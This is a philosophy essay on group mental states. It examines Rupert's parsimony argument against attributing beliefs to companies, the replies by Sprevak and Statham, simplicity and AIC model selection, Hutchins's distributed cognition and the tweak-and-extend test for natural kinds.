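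This last point helps the realist. People also predict what companies will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, often successfully. If such success is independent evidence that individuals have mental states, it should count for something with companies too. Rupert can answer that the employees' beliefs already explain the successful predictions about companies. But an opponent could say that neurons likewise explain the successful predictions about employees. To resist that comparison, Rupert needs his second reply, which is the one he emphasises.

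### Surplus within a domain

The second reply distinguishes two uses of the razor. *Within-domain elimination* removes surplus instances of a kind of state that a science already recognises. Psychologists already accept beliefs and intentions, so if those of the employees explain what Microsoft does, there is no need to attribute more to the company itself. The other use is to decide whether to recognise a kind of state at all, as when philosophers ask whether neuroscience should replace psychology and its beliefs. Philosophers usually defend psychology by pointing to patterns in intelligent behaviour that neuroscientists have no natural way to describe, since many different brain states can realise the same belief. Rupert accepts this defence but thinks it doesn't support group mental states.

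The distinction is sensible. If one burglar could have left all the footprints in a house, the police should not posit a second. The same reasoning does not require them to stop believing in burglars just because physics can explain the footprints, since whether to talk about burglars at all is a separate question from how many there were.

But within-domain elimination applies only if group states and members' states belong to the same domain. Rupert takes the premise that they do from his opponents. Realists say that companies have beliefs in the same sense that people do, and Sprevak and Statham, who criticise Rupert's argument, agree that ascribing utterly alien states to a group would not be ascribing a mind to it. A realist could avoid the argument by saying that a company's "beliefs" are a different kind of state, but that would give up the claim in dispute. Rupert allows that group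 states of some other kind might be of great scientific interest.

So he does not beg the question by treating the states as the same kind. But belonging to the same kind is not enough to make a state surplus. A table has a mass, and so does each of its particles. The particles' masses account for the reading when someone puts the table on a scale, but the table still has a mass. That mass is made up of the particles' masses, whereas a second burglar would be a separate thing from the first. If a company's belief is made up of its members' attitudes and practices, it is more like the table's mass than like a second burglar.

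Rupert anticipates this and grants that a good theory can give some instances of a property an "ontological free pass". For example, physics entails that a rigid body has a mass, even if that mass turns out to have no causal power beyond that of the body's parts. Perhaps our best theory of cognition similarly entails that certain groups have cognitive states. Rupert answers that typical groups do not qualify, because their states differ too much from those that cognitive scientists study in individuals, such as the contents of short-term memory.

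This answer may be correct, but it means the razor applies to only a narrow range of group states. A group state that closely resembled a person's belief would be accepted whether or not it explained anything distinctive. One that was completely unlike a belief would fall outside psychology, and the rule against surplus beliefs would not apply to it. The razor excludes only the states in between, which are similar enough to beliefs to count as cognitive but too different for a theory of individual minds to guarantee them. We therefore have to settle most of the question by comparing groups with people before we can apply parsimony.

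Huebner has a subtler version of the objection that stays within psychology. When someone recognises a friend across the street, part of her visual system represents the friend's face, and she believes that her friend is there. If the states of parts of her mind carry the content of her belief, the belief should be surplus under the rule of within-domain elimination.

Rupert accepts the result. He thinks individual cognition is just the activity of the mechanisms in a person's head, and that we should reject beliefs of the whole person, at least if these are meant to be distinct from collections of the mechanisms' states. He later adds that most philosophers who believe in states of the whole person take them to be different in kind from the states of the parts. If so, the objection is not about a single domain.

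The qualification about collections allows a person's belief to exist as long as it is nothing more than a collection of states of her parts. A redundant realist wants to say the same about a company's belief, with employees as the parts. Rupert could respond that the mechanisms in one head form an integrated system and that the employees of a company do not. That would be a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it concerns how the parts work together, not how many beliefs we should posit.

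### Patterns, realisers and norms

Realists can reply that groups, like individual minds, may show distinctive patterns that we can describe only at their own level. Rupert credits this reply to Sydney Shoemaker. He answers that a pattern requires a new domain only when the facts underlying it are a disorderly mix from some other domain, as the neural facts underlying a belief are. Group behaviour combines the behaviour of things that psychology already covers, so he concludes that its patterns don't require a new domain.

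But facts from a single domain can also be highly varied. A company may decide to buy a supplier through a vote, a chief executive's approval or an old resolution, and these have little in common psychologically. Realists want to describe such cases by adding a subject to an existing science, so they do not need a new one. Rupert's answer does not rule out this addition.

Rupert has a good answer to List and Pettit's claim that we have little chance of tracking or persuading a group by thinking about its members. List and Pettit themselves describe a form of premise-based voting in which specialists vote on each premise. Rupert points out that anyone who knows the procedure knows which specialists to talk to, and that an entire lobbying industry depends on this kind of knowledge.

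Mark Sprevak asked why members' cognitive states should not realise the group's, with both being real in their own right. Rupert replies that philosophers introduced realisation to explain how different domains, such as psychology and neuroscience, can each have their own laws and still describe one physical world. He argues that using it within a single domain "muddies such a picture to no good end" and would need independent empirical support.

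This is a weak reply, because the purpose for which philosophers introduced a concept does not settle where it applies. In biology, some living things are made of other living things. Goldstone and Gureckis mention the volvox, a green alga that we can regard either as one organism or as a colony of single-celled ones. The activities of its cells make up the life of the whole, and biologists don't need to choose between the two. However, the example supports redundant realists more than non-redundant ones, since the colony's life may be nothing beyond what its cells do together.

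Rupert is inclined to favour a stricter standard, under which a pattern supports belief in group states only if members' states do not realise it at all. He thinks groups almost certainly fail this test. But human minds would fail a similar test if brains realise them, and he sets the standard aside as a peculiarity of his own metaphysics.

Chris Heathwood and Harold Hodes objected that if it is true that Microsoft intends to develop an operating system, then Microsoft must have that intention. Rupert answers with his comparison to the average family. He defines a state as a single thing's having a property, so Microsoft has no cognitive state if only its employees have cognitive properties.

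A realist may object that no actual family is the average family, whereas Microsoft exists and owns buildings. But some sentences about real groups work the way Rupert describes. "The team has the flu" can be true, and the team exists, but the team is not an additional patient for a doctor who has treated every player.

Rupert treats shared intentions, such as those of people who move a heavy table together, in the same way. Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden explain these intentions by how each person identifies with the group or commits to its goals. Rupert accepts that such a theory may explain why sentences about group intentions are true. But players who care how many games their team wins, and believe that their teammates care too, already have all the attitudes we need to explain the team's results.

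Other critics, including Margaret Battin and Elijah Millgram, suggested that groups might be cognitive agents because we hold them to norms, such as standards of rationality. Rupert replies that people invent norms, learn them, agree to follow them and write them down, and that individual psychology can explain all of this. List and Pettit make a related argument that the blame we can fairly assign to individuals sometimes falls short of what a wrong deserves, so a group agent must bear the rest. Rupert regards such intuitions as facts about people for cognitive scientists to explain, not as evidence about which agents exist. His reply will not persuade someone who thinks moral argument can establish who is responsible, but it is consistent with his reliance on cognitive science throughout.

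He also considers that being in a group can change how people behave, but this does not make the group's own state cognitive. Seeing a tree can likewise lead a botanist to give an intelligent lecture about it, even though the tree does not think.

### Groups and basic actions

In a footnote, Rupert sketches a different argument, which does not rely on parsimony. A person usually does one thing by doing another. She warns the police by flipping a light switch, and flips the switch by reaching for it. The chain ends in a *basic action*, one that she does not carry out by means of any further intentional action. In the human case, a fairly self-contained motor routine produces it. The argument then goes as follows:

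1. A system can perform an intentional action only by way of one of its own basic actions.
2. Groups perform no basic actions, because they carry out everything they do through the basic actions of other intentional systems, namely people.
3. Therefore groups perform no intentional actions.

Microsoft, for example, makes Sally an offer by having someone send a letter, and that person does so by moving their fingers. The finger movements are the sender's basic actions, not Microsoft's.

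The argument depends on whose further actions count. Sending the letter might be a basic action of Microsoft's because *Microsoft* does nothing else to send it. To rule this out, we have to say that an action is not basic if anyone at all performs another intentional action to carry it out. But then the first premise is open to doubt. Imagine a woman whose nerves have failed, and whose muscles are operated by tiny intelligent creatures that obey every signal from her brain. When she decides to wave and her arm goes up, it is natural to say she waved intentionally, although the creatures acted intentionally too.

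Rupert limits the claim to typical groups. He notes that an automated factory might carry out a company's actions much as motor routines carry out a person's. Oddly, this exception implies that a company might become able to act intentionally by replacing its last machine operator with an automatic control system, even if its managers made all their decisions as before.

### Who has to show what?

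Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) say in *Recognizing group cognition* that anyone who denies a priori that cognitive properties can occur at several levels of organisation must explain why those properties get "stuck" at one. This is a fair challenge to the basic-action argument, which Rupert himself describes as more a priori than his main one. It does not answer the parsimony argument, in which Rupert leaves open whether cognition can occur above the individual level and claims that realists have not yet found a case where a group's cognition explains something that its members' cognition does not.

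Rupert ends the 2014 chapter by saying that nothing in it rules out group cognitive states. He leaves open whether some group has a cognitive system of its own that plays a distinctive role. In 2019 he still thinks the prospects are dim, but says much depends on research that nobody has done yet.

It is hard to see what such research could find if any account of the members' thoughts and interactions counts as a complete explanation. Realists such as List and Pettit agree that a group's states depend entirely on its members and their circumstances, so such an account would always exist in principle, however intelligently the group behaved. If the question is empirical, as Rupert says it is, an explanation in terms of the members must be able to fail even when it includes every person and event. For instance, it might correctly trace how a company reached each of a hundred decisions but give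 no indication of what the company would do in the next case.

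## Is an explanation without group minds simpler?

Rupert's critics Sprevak and Statham deny that leaving out group minds makes an explanation simpler. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that Microsoft's development of an operating system has two complete explanations. One is the member-level explanation, and the other adds to it the beliefs and intentions of Microsoft and its teams.

The explanation with group mental states looks obviously less simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* gives a test that supports this impression. A theory is less parsimonious than another if it has all of the other's commitments and at least one more. Sprevak and Statham reply that simplicity can mean several things, and that the member-level explanation is not simpler in any of these senses.

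### Counting kinds

A theory has *qualitative parsimony* to the extent that it posits few kinds of thing. A dualist, who posits mind and matter as two basic kinds, has a less parsimonious theory in this sense than a materialist, who posits only matter. Sprevak and Statham argue that group minds add no new kinds, because realists ascribe to Microsoft the same kinds of mental state that its employees have.

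They are right about this if realists are right about the resemblance, but the point does little to weaken Rupert's argument. He wants to eliminate surplus instances within a domain, so his argument doesn't depend on the number of kinds.

The number of kinds also depends on how we sort things. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether a new particle counts as a new kind if it consists of familiar particles in a new arrangement. We could ask the same about a belief that consists of many people's beliefs and practices. If such a belief is a new kind, realists have to justify adding it.

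### Counting instances

*Quantitative parsimony* means positing few things of each kind. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1973 that he recognised "no presumption whatever" in favour of it. If he was right, adding a few more beliefs does not count against a theory that already includes the beliefs of thousands of employees.

In *Quantitative Parsimony*, Nolan (1997) argues against Lewis with a case from physics. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Physicists in the 1920s and 1930s found that the nucleus lost more energy than the electron carried away. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected particle, later called the neutrino, carried the rest. Two neutrinos with half the missing energy each would also have explained the measurements, as would seventeen million with a tiny share each. Pauli and Enrico Fermi, who developed the theory, worked with one. Nolan points out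 that if the number of particles did not matter, they should have left it open, and he thinks it would be odd to say that they made a mistake.

Nolan finds the same preference in chemistry. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen produce two volumes of steam. Amedeo Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, so each molecule of oxygen had to split between two molecules of steam. He inferred that an oxygen molecule contains two atoms. Any larger even number would have fitted the measurements as well, but Nolan thinks choosing one without a special reason would have been arbitrary.

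Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, offers a reason to prefer explanations that posit fewer things of the same kind. Beta decay seemed to lose half a unit of spin, a property of particles that physicists expect to be conserved. One neutrino with a spin of 1/2 would account for the loss, as would ten with a spin of 1/20 each. But no experiment had ever found a missing spin of 1/20. Anyone who posits one neutrino can say that particles with such a small spin do not exist, but positing ten requires explaining why they never appear singly. Baker limits this argument to cases in which several similar things each contribute part of a total effect.

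In *Quantitative parsimony*, Jansson and Tallant (2016) give a probabilistic justification for preferring theories that posit fewer entities in particular cases. In *The Perils of Parsimony*, Roche (2018) argues that a more parsimonious theory is not more probable, other things being equal. Philosophers therefore still disagree about whether parsimony is a sign of truth.

Each of the seventeen million neutrinos would carry some of the missing energy, so each would help explain the loss. Nolan therefore separates the preference for smaller numbers from a ban on things that explain nothing. Rupert thinks that Microsoft's intention, unlike the neutrinos, would explain only what the employees' states already fully explain. He needs only the ban, which he could accept even if Lewis were right that the number of things posited doesn't matter.

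### Can we count beliefs?

Sprevak and Statham accept Nolan's principle for the sake of argument but deny that group beliefs increase the total. Suppose we attribute three mental states to Microsoft's chief executive: an intention to develop a new operating system, a belief that the company needs one financially, and a desire to make money for the company. If we count every employee's states this way and then add Microsoft's, the total goes up.

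They object that this method treats beliefs as separate items, each of which could exist without the others. Someone who believes that her house has six rooms also believes that it has more than three, even if she never thinks about it, because she would agree if asked. She also believes that it has fewer than seven rooms, fewer than eight, and so on without end. If beliefs are dispositions of this sort, one person already has infinitely many, so the member-level explanation is committed to infinitely many beliefs, and adding Microsoft's does not change the total.

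This argument proves too much, because it implies that no extra mind could ever make an explanation less simple, even one that affected nothing. Suppose someone claims that a ghost in Microsoft's car park also wants a new operating system but never affects anything. The ghost may have infinitely many beliefs, but the employees already do, so the total number of beliefs is the same with or without it.

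Sprevak and Statham could answer that the ghost adds to the number of minds, which we can count. But then we have to count Microsoft's mind too, unless the member-level explanation already includes it.

Comparing infinite totals can also miss real differences. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, in the sense that we can pair them off, yet the whole numbers include all the even numbers and the odd ones. The encyclopedia's test is whether one theory has all the commitments of the other and more, which requires no counting. Sprevak and Statham's two explanations seem to be related in exactly this way.

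Nolan had already considered a similar argument. Many philosophers believe that infinitely many numbers exist, so adding seventeen million neutrinos does not increase the number of things they believe in. Nolan replied that we should count each kind of thing separately. Sprevak and Statham follow this rule, but the infinity in their argument is within a single kind, belief.

Nolan's reasoning suggests we should then count something more specific. We could count thinkers, or only the beliefs from which the others follow, since the homeowner doesn't need a separate state for each number of rooms her house doesn't have. We could also count *occurrent* states, those active at a given moment, since Sprevak and Statham concede that a finite brain can have only a limited number of these at once.

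### Is the organisation already a mind?

Their argument about *cognitive architecture* is stronger. A cognitive architecture is an integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behaviour. In a person, it includes working memory and the mechanisms for understanding language and recognising objects. Rupert thinks that if the architectures of individual employees, which we already accept, account for what Microsoft does, it is "gratuitous" to add another for the company.

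Sprevak and Statham reply that realists do not have to add a group mind to the member-level explanation. That explanation already includes Microsoft's executive, departments, stored records, and the rules that connect them, because it could not otherwise explain how thousands of people coordinate their work. Realists claim that this organisation *is* a cognitive architecture. If they are right, they have redescribed something that both sides accept, as astronomers did when they discovered that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet.

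An identity of this kind would distinguish the company's mind from the ghost's, which is not identical to anything in the member-level explanation. But we would need evidence for the identity. A tax office and a telephone network also have parts, records and rules, and we would not accept that each has a mind just because the claim adds no new structure. Rupert himself calls it an open empirical question whether groups have cognitive architectures, and neither side can answer it by appealing to simplicity.

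The identity also covers only the architecture. Sprevak and Statham say that Microsoft's intentions are distinct from those of any employee, so they also need the argument about infinite numbers. A realist could instead extend the identity to the intentions. Microsoft's intention to develop an operating system might be a particular arrangement of people's plans, approved budgets and instructions. No employee has that intention, but the member-level explanation already includes everything that makes it up. Sylvan's redundant realist says something similar about a court's belief.

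This rebuts the charge of extravagance better than the appeal to infinity does, but it is harder for non-redundant realists to accept. They could rely on the word "readily" and say that no usable formula picks out all the arrangements that would count. The member-level explanation would then leave out only a useful description, not an additional thing.

Another option is to revise the razor. The metaphysician Jonathan Schaffer holds that it should apply only to *fundamental* things, not to things that depend on them. He calls this principle "the Laser". List and Pettit agree that a group's states depend on its members, so the Laser would not count against those states. Sam Baron and Jonathan Tallant object that such revisions do not fit the way scientists choose between theories. Even if Schaffer is right, the Laser only removes an objection to group states and gives no reason to believe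 in them.

### Fewer primitives and shorter explanations

Simplicity can also concern how we state a theory. Philosophers often call this *elegance*, to distinguish it from parsimony about what exists. The two can conflict. When astronomers posited Neptune, they added a planet but avoided complicating the laws of motion.

One measure of a theory's elegance is the number of *primitive* terms, those it uses without defining them. Sprevak and Statham argue that a group-level explanation needs no more of these than a member-level one, because we can define what it means for Microsoft to intend something using terms for employees, rules and equipment that the member-level explanation already contains.

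Simplicity is a problem for non-redundant realists, who hold that groups have mental states that our explanations need. If we can define "Microsoft intends" in terms of individuals, we can replace it with its definition, and the group's intention looks redundant. If we cannot, the phrase seems to add a primitive term, which makes the realists' theory less simple.

Functionalists have a better answer because they can define "*x* intends that *p*" by what such a state does, and use the same expression for employees and companies. Extending it to a new subject adds nothing to the vocabulary, just as physicists did not need a new word for mass when they discovered a new planet. But this answer works only if the company's state plays the same role as an employee's, which we cannot establish by counting terms.

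The other measure of simplicity is the length of the explanation. Suppose Microsoft uses some figures from an old project stored on a hard drive. A member-level explanation might describe how the drive encodes the figures, how an employee reads and understands them, why she trusts them, and how she passes them on to colleagues. At the group level, we can say that Microsoft retrieved the figures from its long-term memory.

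Sprevak and Statham compare this to an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has a poor memory, looks up the address in his notebook to get to a museum. Clark and Chalmers argue that we can treat the notebook as part of his memory, and that explaining his trip through a belief about what the notebook contains is pointlessly complex.

The shorter explanation leaves out details that may matter. If the employee misread the figures, we need to know about her. An individualist can also leave out details and say "someone looked up the figures and told the team", which is about as short as the sentence about Microsoft's memory. So brevity is a reason to use group-level terms only if they summarise the facts better than any equally short description of people and procedures.

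The length of an explanation also depends on the language used to state it. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". In Sober's version, something is grue at a given time if it is green and the time is before 2050, or blue and the time is after 2050. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. "All emeralds are green" is short in English, but in a language with "grue" and "bleen" instead of our colour words, we would have to say that emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen afterwards. Likewise, if a company invented one word for a complicated pattern of meetings and approvals, its explanations would become shorter, but the company itself would not have changed. According to the encyclopedia, information theorists can partly answer this worry, because some measures of length become independent of the chosen language in the long run.

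### Simplicity and prediction

Statisticians have a more exact reason for preferring simple models. Sober describes an experiment in which someone heats a sealed pot and records the pressure at different temperatures. The measurements contain small errors. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point, but it will fit the errors as well as the true relationship, so it may predict the next measurement badly. Statisticians call this *overfitting*.

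The usual measure of a model's complexity is its number of adjustable *parameters*, the quantities whose values are estimated from the data. A straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, has two, and a parabola, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², has three. The parabola can never fit worse than the line, because setting *c* to zero makes it a line. So if fit were all that mattered, we would never have a reason to choose the line.

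The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how to weigh fit against complexity. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought his result into the philosophy of science in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). The usual form of Akaike's criterion is

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the probability that the model gives to the observed data with the best-fitting parameter values. The logarithm of *L* is the *log-likelihood*. When the data are yes-or-no outcomes, a log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. A lower AIC is better.

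Imagine that an analyst has records of 200 occasions on which a company could have bid for a supplier. She tries to predict when it will bid. Her group model treats the company as a single agent. It has four parameters, which are a baseline tendency to bid and the weights that the company gives to price, its own stocks, and the supplier's finances. Her member-level model has the same four parameters for each of ten managers, making 40 in all. The results, which are invented, are as follows:

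| Model | Parameters (*k*) | Log-likelihood (ln *L*) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 4 | −120 | 8 + 240 = 248 |
| Member-level | 40 | −95 | 80 + 190 = 270 |

The group model's score is 22 points better, although it fits the records less closely. The member-level model has 36 extra parameters, so its log-likelihood would have to be more than 36 higher for it to score better, and it is only 25 higher. The analyst should expect the group model to predict the company's next bids more accurately, because much of the member-level model's better fit is probably due to chance.

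Another such criterion, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), penalises each parameter more heavily than AIC does when the data set is large, so it would favour the group model by a wider margin here. According to Sober, AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source, while BIC estimates how probable the existing data are on average across all the parameter values that the model allows.

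### From prediction to existence

Even if the group model predicted better, that would not show that the company has intentions. In *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (2002), Sober explains how a false model can predict better than a true one. Suppose we measure samples from two large fields of corn and find average heights of 62 and 64 inches. The fields' true averages almost certainly differ at least slightly. Yet a model that treats them as equal and estimates 63 inches for both may predict the next samples more accurately, because the observed gap may be largely due to chance in sampling. A scientist can reasonably use this model to make predictions without believing that it is true.

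The result also depends on how much data the analyst has. With 2,000 occasions instead of 200, the member-level model's advantage in log-likelihood might grow from 25 to 80. The penalty for its extra parameters would stay the same, so it would now score better than the group-level model. But collecting more records can't change whether the company had intentions, so the group-level model's better score on the smaller dataset doesn't show that it did.

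A model with fewer parameters also doesn't necessarily posit fewer things. According to the encyclopedia, an elliptical orbit requires more parameters than a circular one but not more planets. The analyst's group model has four numbers that relate circumstances to bids, and a fictionalist could use it without believing that the company wants anything. An individualist could build another four-parameter model, for instance of a typical manager, and it might do just as well. The comparison tests two particular models, so it provides little evidence about individualism in general.

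AIC is even less help with the dispute between Rupert and his critics. Sprevak and Statham's two explanations make the same predictions about everything Microsoft and its employees will do. If we turned them into statistical models, they would give the same probabilities to the same data, so their scores would be equal unless the group's states added adjustable parameters. Sober argues that the reason for using simplicity to choose between theories that make different predictions does not apply to theories that make the same ones.

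This is also a problem for Rupert, because he cannot use the statisticians' justification to defend his appeal to parsimony. The philosopher of science Marc Lange reports that Michael Huemer and Sober each examined whether the best grounds for parsimony in science also support its use in philosophy, and both concluded that they mostly do not. Sober was more cautious, and allowed that a few philosophical arguments do meet the scientific standard.

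Sober shows what a justification could look like with two students, Al and Beth, who look out at a lake and both think that there is a boat with a red sail. It is simpler to suppose that they are looking at the same object than at two different ones. Suppose 1% of the objects on the lake are boats with red sails, and each student has a 90% chance of having this thought when looking at one and a 1% chance otherwise. Their matching thoughts are then about 23 times as probable if they are looking at the same object as if they are looking at different ones. But if each student picked an object at random, they are less likely to have picked the same one when there are more objects. With these figures, the simpler explanation is more probable only if there are at most 23 objects on the lake.

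So facts about eyesight and boats support the simpler explanation, which can lose that support if the lake is crowded. Rupert has no comparable facts about group minds. If the employees' thoughts and actions already account for everything Microsoft does, the evidence is equally probable whether or not Microsoft also has an intention.

Probability does support a weaker version of the razor. The claim that Microsoft's employees have certain beliefs is at least as probable as the claim that they have those beliefs and Microsoft has one too. But this justifies only declining to assert that Microsoft has a belief, which the encyclopedia calls the *agnostic* razor. Under the *atheistic* razor, we should deny that the surplus thing exists. Rupert's tentative conclusion that groups have no cognitive states requires this stronger version.

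Rupert therefore needs parsimony about what exists, specifically a rule that we should reject idle posits. Neither a shorter explanation nor a better AIC score would establish his conclusion. The rule applies only if he can first show that group states are idle and that they are not identical to something he already accepts.

List's indispensability argument can make more use of elegance and predictive accuracy, since these might show that some of the best models in social science treat groups as agents. To conclude that groups have intentions, he also has to show that the models succeed because they describe those intentions, and not merely because they have few parameters. An analyst could look for evidence of this by changing what the company's supposed intention depends on and checking whether its behaviour changes as the model predicts. Akaike's framework is more useful once we have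 granted that something has a mental state. In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober apply it to an organism in a neural state already taken to encode a belief, and ask how to choose between hypotheses about what the belief represents.

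## Are group states the same kind of thing as individual mental states?

A state of a company may help to explain what the company does without being a belief or an intention. Realists about group states must therefore also claim that these states are the same kind of cognitive state as those of individual people, and Rupert includes this claim in his definition of realism. If the United Kingdom literally believes that leaving the European Union is in its interest, it has a belief in the same sense as a voter does.

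The question is whether "belief", applied to both people and companies, names a single *natural kind*, a grouping that scientists use successfully to explain and predict things. Using the same word for both does not establish this. People call two different minerals "jade", so a chemist who has analysed one cannot assume that the other has the same composition.

### The argument from similarity

Many realists argue that group states are the same kind of thing as individual mental states because groups and people process information in similar ways. The best-known example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on US Navy ships. One person can usually track a ship's position in open water, but near land the calculations may be too much for one person, so a team takes over.

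In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins describe how the team works. Observers look through telescopic sights and report the directions of landmarks as three-digit numbers. A plotter draws each direction as a line on a chart. Two lines are enough to locate the ship, but the plotter always uses three, which form a small triangle where they cross. A wrong number makes the triangle larger. The teams made surprisingly many errors but caught nearly all of them, so someone who saw only the final positions would not have suspected how many there were.

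*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes the work of a ship's navigation team as a computation that carries information about the ship's position through sights, spoken numbers and pencil lines. Cognitive scientists describe an individual's thinking in much the same way, as a series of changes to inner representations. Hutchins takes no position on what happens inside each sailor's head. He concludes that groups must have cognitive properties that we cannot predict from those of their members.

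In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins makes a similar argument about memory in an airliner. As pilots slow down to land, they must change the shape of the wings at certain speeds, which depend on the plane's weight. For a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 weighing 122,000 pounds, a printed card gives a minimum of 227 knots for the wings in their normal shape and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilots slide small markers to these speeds on the edge of the airspeed dial. They can then check how close the needle is to a marker instead of recalling a number. Hutchins argues that the markers are part of how the whole cockpit remembers, and that they do not improve the pilots' own memories.

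Hutchins is right that a theory of the pilots' memories alone could not explain how they land at the right speed. But a member-level explanation can include the card and the markers too. The resemblance to human memory is also limited. Hutchins points out that a marker is much less likely than a pilot to "forget" a speed, and that interruptions and distractions hardly affect it. Psychologists who study memory are interested in forgetting and the effects of such disruptions.

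In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone ask whether groups have particular capacities, such as memory and problem solving, rather than beginning with a definition of cognition. They rely on a *social parity principle*: a process that a group carries out is a cognitive process of the group if we would call the same process cognitive in someone's head.

Huebner (2013), in *Macrocognition*, is more demanding. He ascribes a mind to a group only if it contains specialised parts that work together closely enough to produce flexible, goal-directed behaviour. Wringe, in a review of *Macrocognition*, lists three situations in which Huebner would not ascribe mental states to a group:

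- The group is organised to carry out the aims of a few powerful people.
- Its behaviour results from simple rules that individuals follow.
- The members do the group's computing using capacities of the same kind as the one we want to ascribe to the group.

Huebner thinks particle physicists at CERN may form a group with a mind, but that the Manhattan Project did not, because its structure served Robert Oppenheimer's goals. He also thinks that some collective minds are more like those of honeybees or cats than those of people, and that groups are unlikely to be believers in the fullest sense.

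Some of these writers defend stronger claims than others. In *How to Argue for Group Cognition*, Theiner (2012) ranks three claims from weakest to strongest: that a group is a cognitive system, that it carries out cognitive processes, and that it has cognitive states. Hutchins's observations mostly support the two weaker claims. The dispute about whether a company believes or intends anything concerns the strongest.

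### Four people and a piano

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig argues that the similarity argument confuses *distributed cognition*, in which several people contribute their knowledge and skills to a shared task, with *group-level cognition*, in which the group itself has thoughts. The navigation team clearly engages in distributed cognition, but it does not follow that the team thinks.

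Ludwig's argument begins with the grammar of sentences about groups. "We lifted a piano" can mean that each of us lifted one separately. If it means that we did it together, he analyses it as follows:

(∃*e*)(each *x* of us)(agent(*e*, *x*) and lifting(*e*, a piano))

On this analysis, "We lifted the piano" means that there was a single event in which a piano went up, and each of us helped to bring it about. The only agents are the individual people. "We solved the crossword" has the same structure. Four people can therefore solve a problem that none of them could have solved alone, and this does not require a fifth thinker, just as lifting a piano together does not require a fifth person.

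This undermines the inference that the group must have planned and reasoned about the whole problem because one person solving it alone would have had to. One person lifting the piano alone would have been the only agent of the lifting, but the group was not.

Ludwig also imagines several people who work on a problem one after another, each spending a lifetime on it and building on the previous person's work. Together they solve it, but they are never all alive at the same time, and at any moment all the thinking happens in one person's head.

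Ludwig then asks what "the same process" means in the parity principle. If two processes are the same whenever they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, the principle is false, because a machine that looked up every answer in a huge list would give the right outputs without any intelligence. If the steps in between also have to match, we must already know whether those steps are cognitive, so imagining them inside a head doesn't help.

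This is a little unfair to the principle, which can still help against someone whose only reason for denying that a process is cognitive is that several people carry it out. But removing that prejudice provides no evidence for group cognition. Ludwig accepts that a group could in principle have a mind, and his argument does not depend on rejecting functionalism. He thinks realists have yet to show, in any actual case, that the group itself represents the problem and wants to solve it.

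### Too much detail or too little

Rupert accepts that if groups shared the features that cognitive scientists use to explain human behaviour, the similarity would be good evidence that groups have mental states, but he thinks it very unlikely that they share them. For example, some researchers hold that when a person reaches for a cup, part of the motor system receives a copy of the command to the arm and quickly simulates the movement, so that it can correct the hand before it misses. Studies of vision and memory describe many such mechanisms, often quirky ones, and a company probably has nothing that works the same way.

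Similarities between group and individual states are much easier to find if we leave out the details. List and Pettit's definition of an agent, for instance, requires only representation, motivation and action. Rupert replies that a description this thin may not explain anything. Cognitive scientists have had success with models of particular mechanisms of representation and motivation, but companies are unlikely to share those mechanisms. The success of these models doesn't show that merely having some motivation or other explains behaviour.

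Theiner, Allen and Goldstone's account of memory illustrates the problem. As Ludwig quotes them, a memory system stores information from experience, gives access to it later, and uses it to deal better with related situations. A garage whose mechanics write down every repair, and check the log when a fault returns, meets all three conditions. But we can't infer from this how long the garage's information will last, what will distort it, or which repairs the mechanics will overlook. Psychologists can answer many such questions about human memory.

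List relies on functionalism, but Rupert argues that it makes List's position harder to defend, because a belief's role connects it to a whole network of perceptions, hopes, fears and memories. A company that seeks profit may resemble a person managing a household budget, but the resemblance covers only a small part of each network. The person might also lie awake worrying about the budget, or be too proud to ask her brother for a loan. List needs a definition of belief detailed enough to explain human behaviour but not so detailed that it excludes companies.

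Realists can answer that it is chauvinist to require group states to resemble human mental states in detail. If having a belief required human motor control, many animals might have no beliefs. Thin categories can also be very useful in explanations. Spiders and lions catch prey in different ways, but ecologists can use similar equations to model how the numbers of predators rise and fall with the supply of prey. "Agent" might be a useful thin category in the same way that "predator" is.

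Rupert takes this point seriously. He says that the human way of thinking is sufficient for cognition but may not be necessary, so a group might have a different form of cognition. But it is hard to say when two things that differ so much are still forms of the same kind.

### The tweak-and-extend test

Rupert proposes judging whether two things are of the same kind by looking at how scientists model them. Scientists often begin with a simple model of one example, then add terms or adjust numbers until it fits others. If our best models of two things are related in this way, and the part the models share helps explain what both things do, that is evidence that the two are of the same kind. Rupert calls this the *tweak-and-extend* account.

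His example of a kind that passes is the harmonic oscillator. Physicists start with an idealised pendulum making small swings:

*x*″ + ω²*x* = 0

Here *x* is the distance of the weight from its resting point, *x*″ is its acceleration, and ω determines how fast it swings. The further the weight is from its resting point, the more strongly it accelerates back. A real pendulum gradually stops, so physicists add a friction term *bx*′, where *x*′ is the velocity. If someone keeps pushing the pendulum, they replace the zero with the push at each time *t*:

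*x*″ + *bx*′ + ω²*x* = *F*(*t*)

The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring. It also describes some electrical circuits, if *x* stands for charge instead of distance.

A *connectionist network*, in which layers of simple units pass activation to one another, provides a contrast. Researchers can change the number of units or the rule for passing on activation and still have a connectionist network, but no reasonable series of changes turns it into a list that pairs each input with an output.

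A critic might object that enough small changes could connect almost any two models. Rupert's simplest answer is to let experts judge when a model has changed beyond recognition. He would prefer a more objective check, in which we vary whatever the models' shared part represents and see whether each system responds as its model predicts. Oscillators pass this check too. Cutting a pendulum's length or the weight on a spring to a quarter doubles the frequency, in both cases because ω doubles.

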